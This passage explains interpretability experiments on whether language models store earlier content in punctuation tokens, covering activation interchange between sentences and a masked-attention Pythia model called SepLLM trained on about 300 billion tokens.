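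Interchange replaces a token's state with one that the model produces for real text. The combination can still be unfamiliar, because a sentence about Dave now ends with the state of a full stop from a sentence about Ben. But general confusion wouldn't lead the model to answer that Ben is purple, so an answer that matches the other text is better evidence of stored content than one that is merely wrong.

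Training a model under a mask also removes the objection, much as retraining on stripped text does for deletion. Chen and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. Beyond nearby text, the model could see only the first tokens and the separators. They report that this model, SepLLM, reached the same training loss as an ordinary transformer with 28 per cent less computation. Small models can therefore learn to condense text into punctuation when they can't read the distant words directly. An ordinary model can read those words, so it may never learn to rely on its commas as much.
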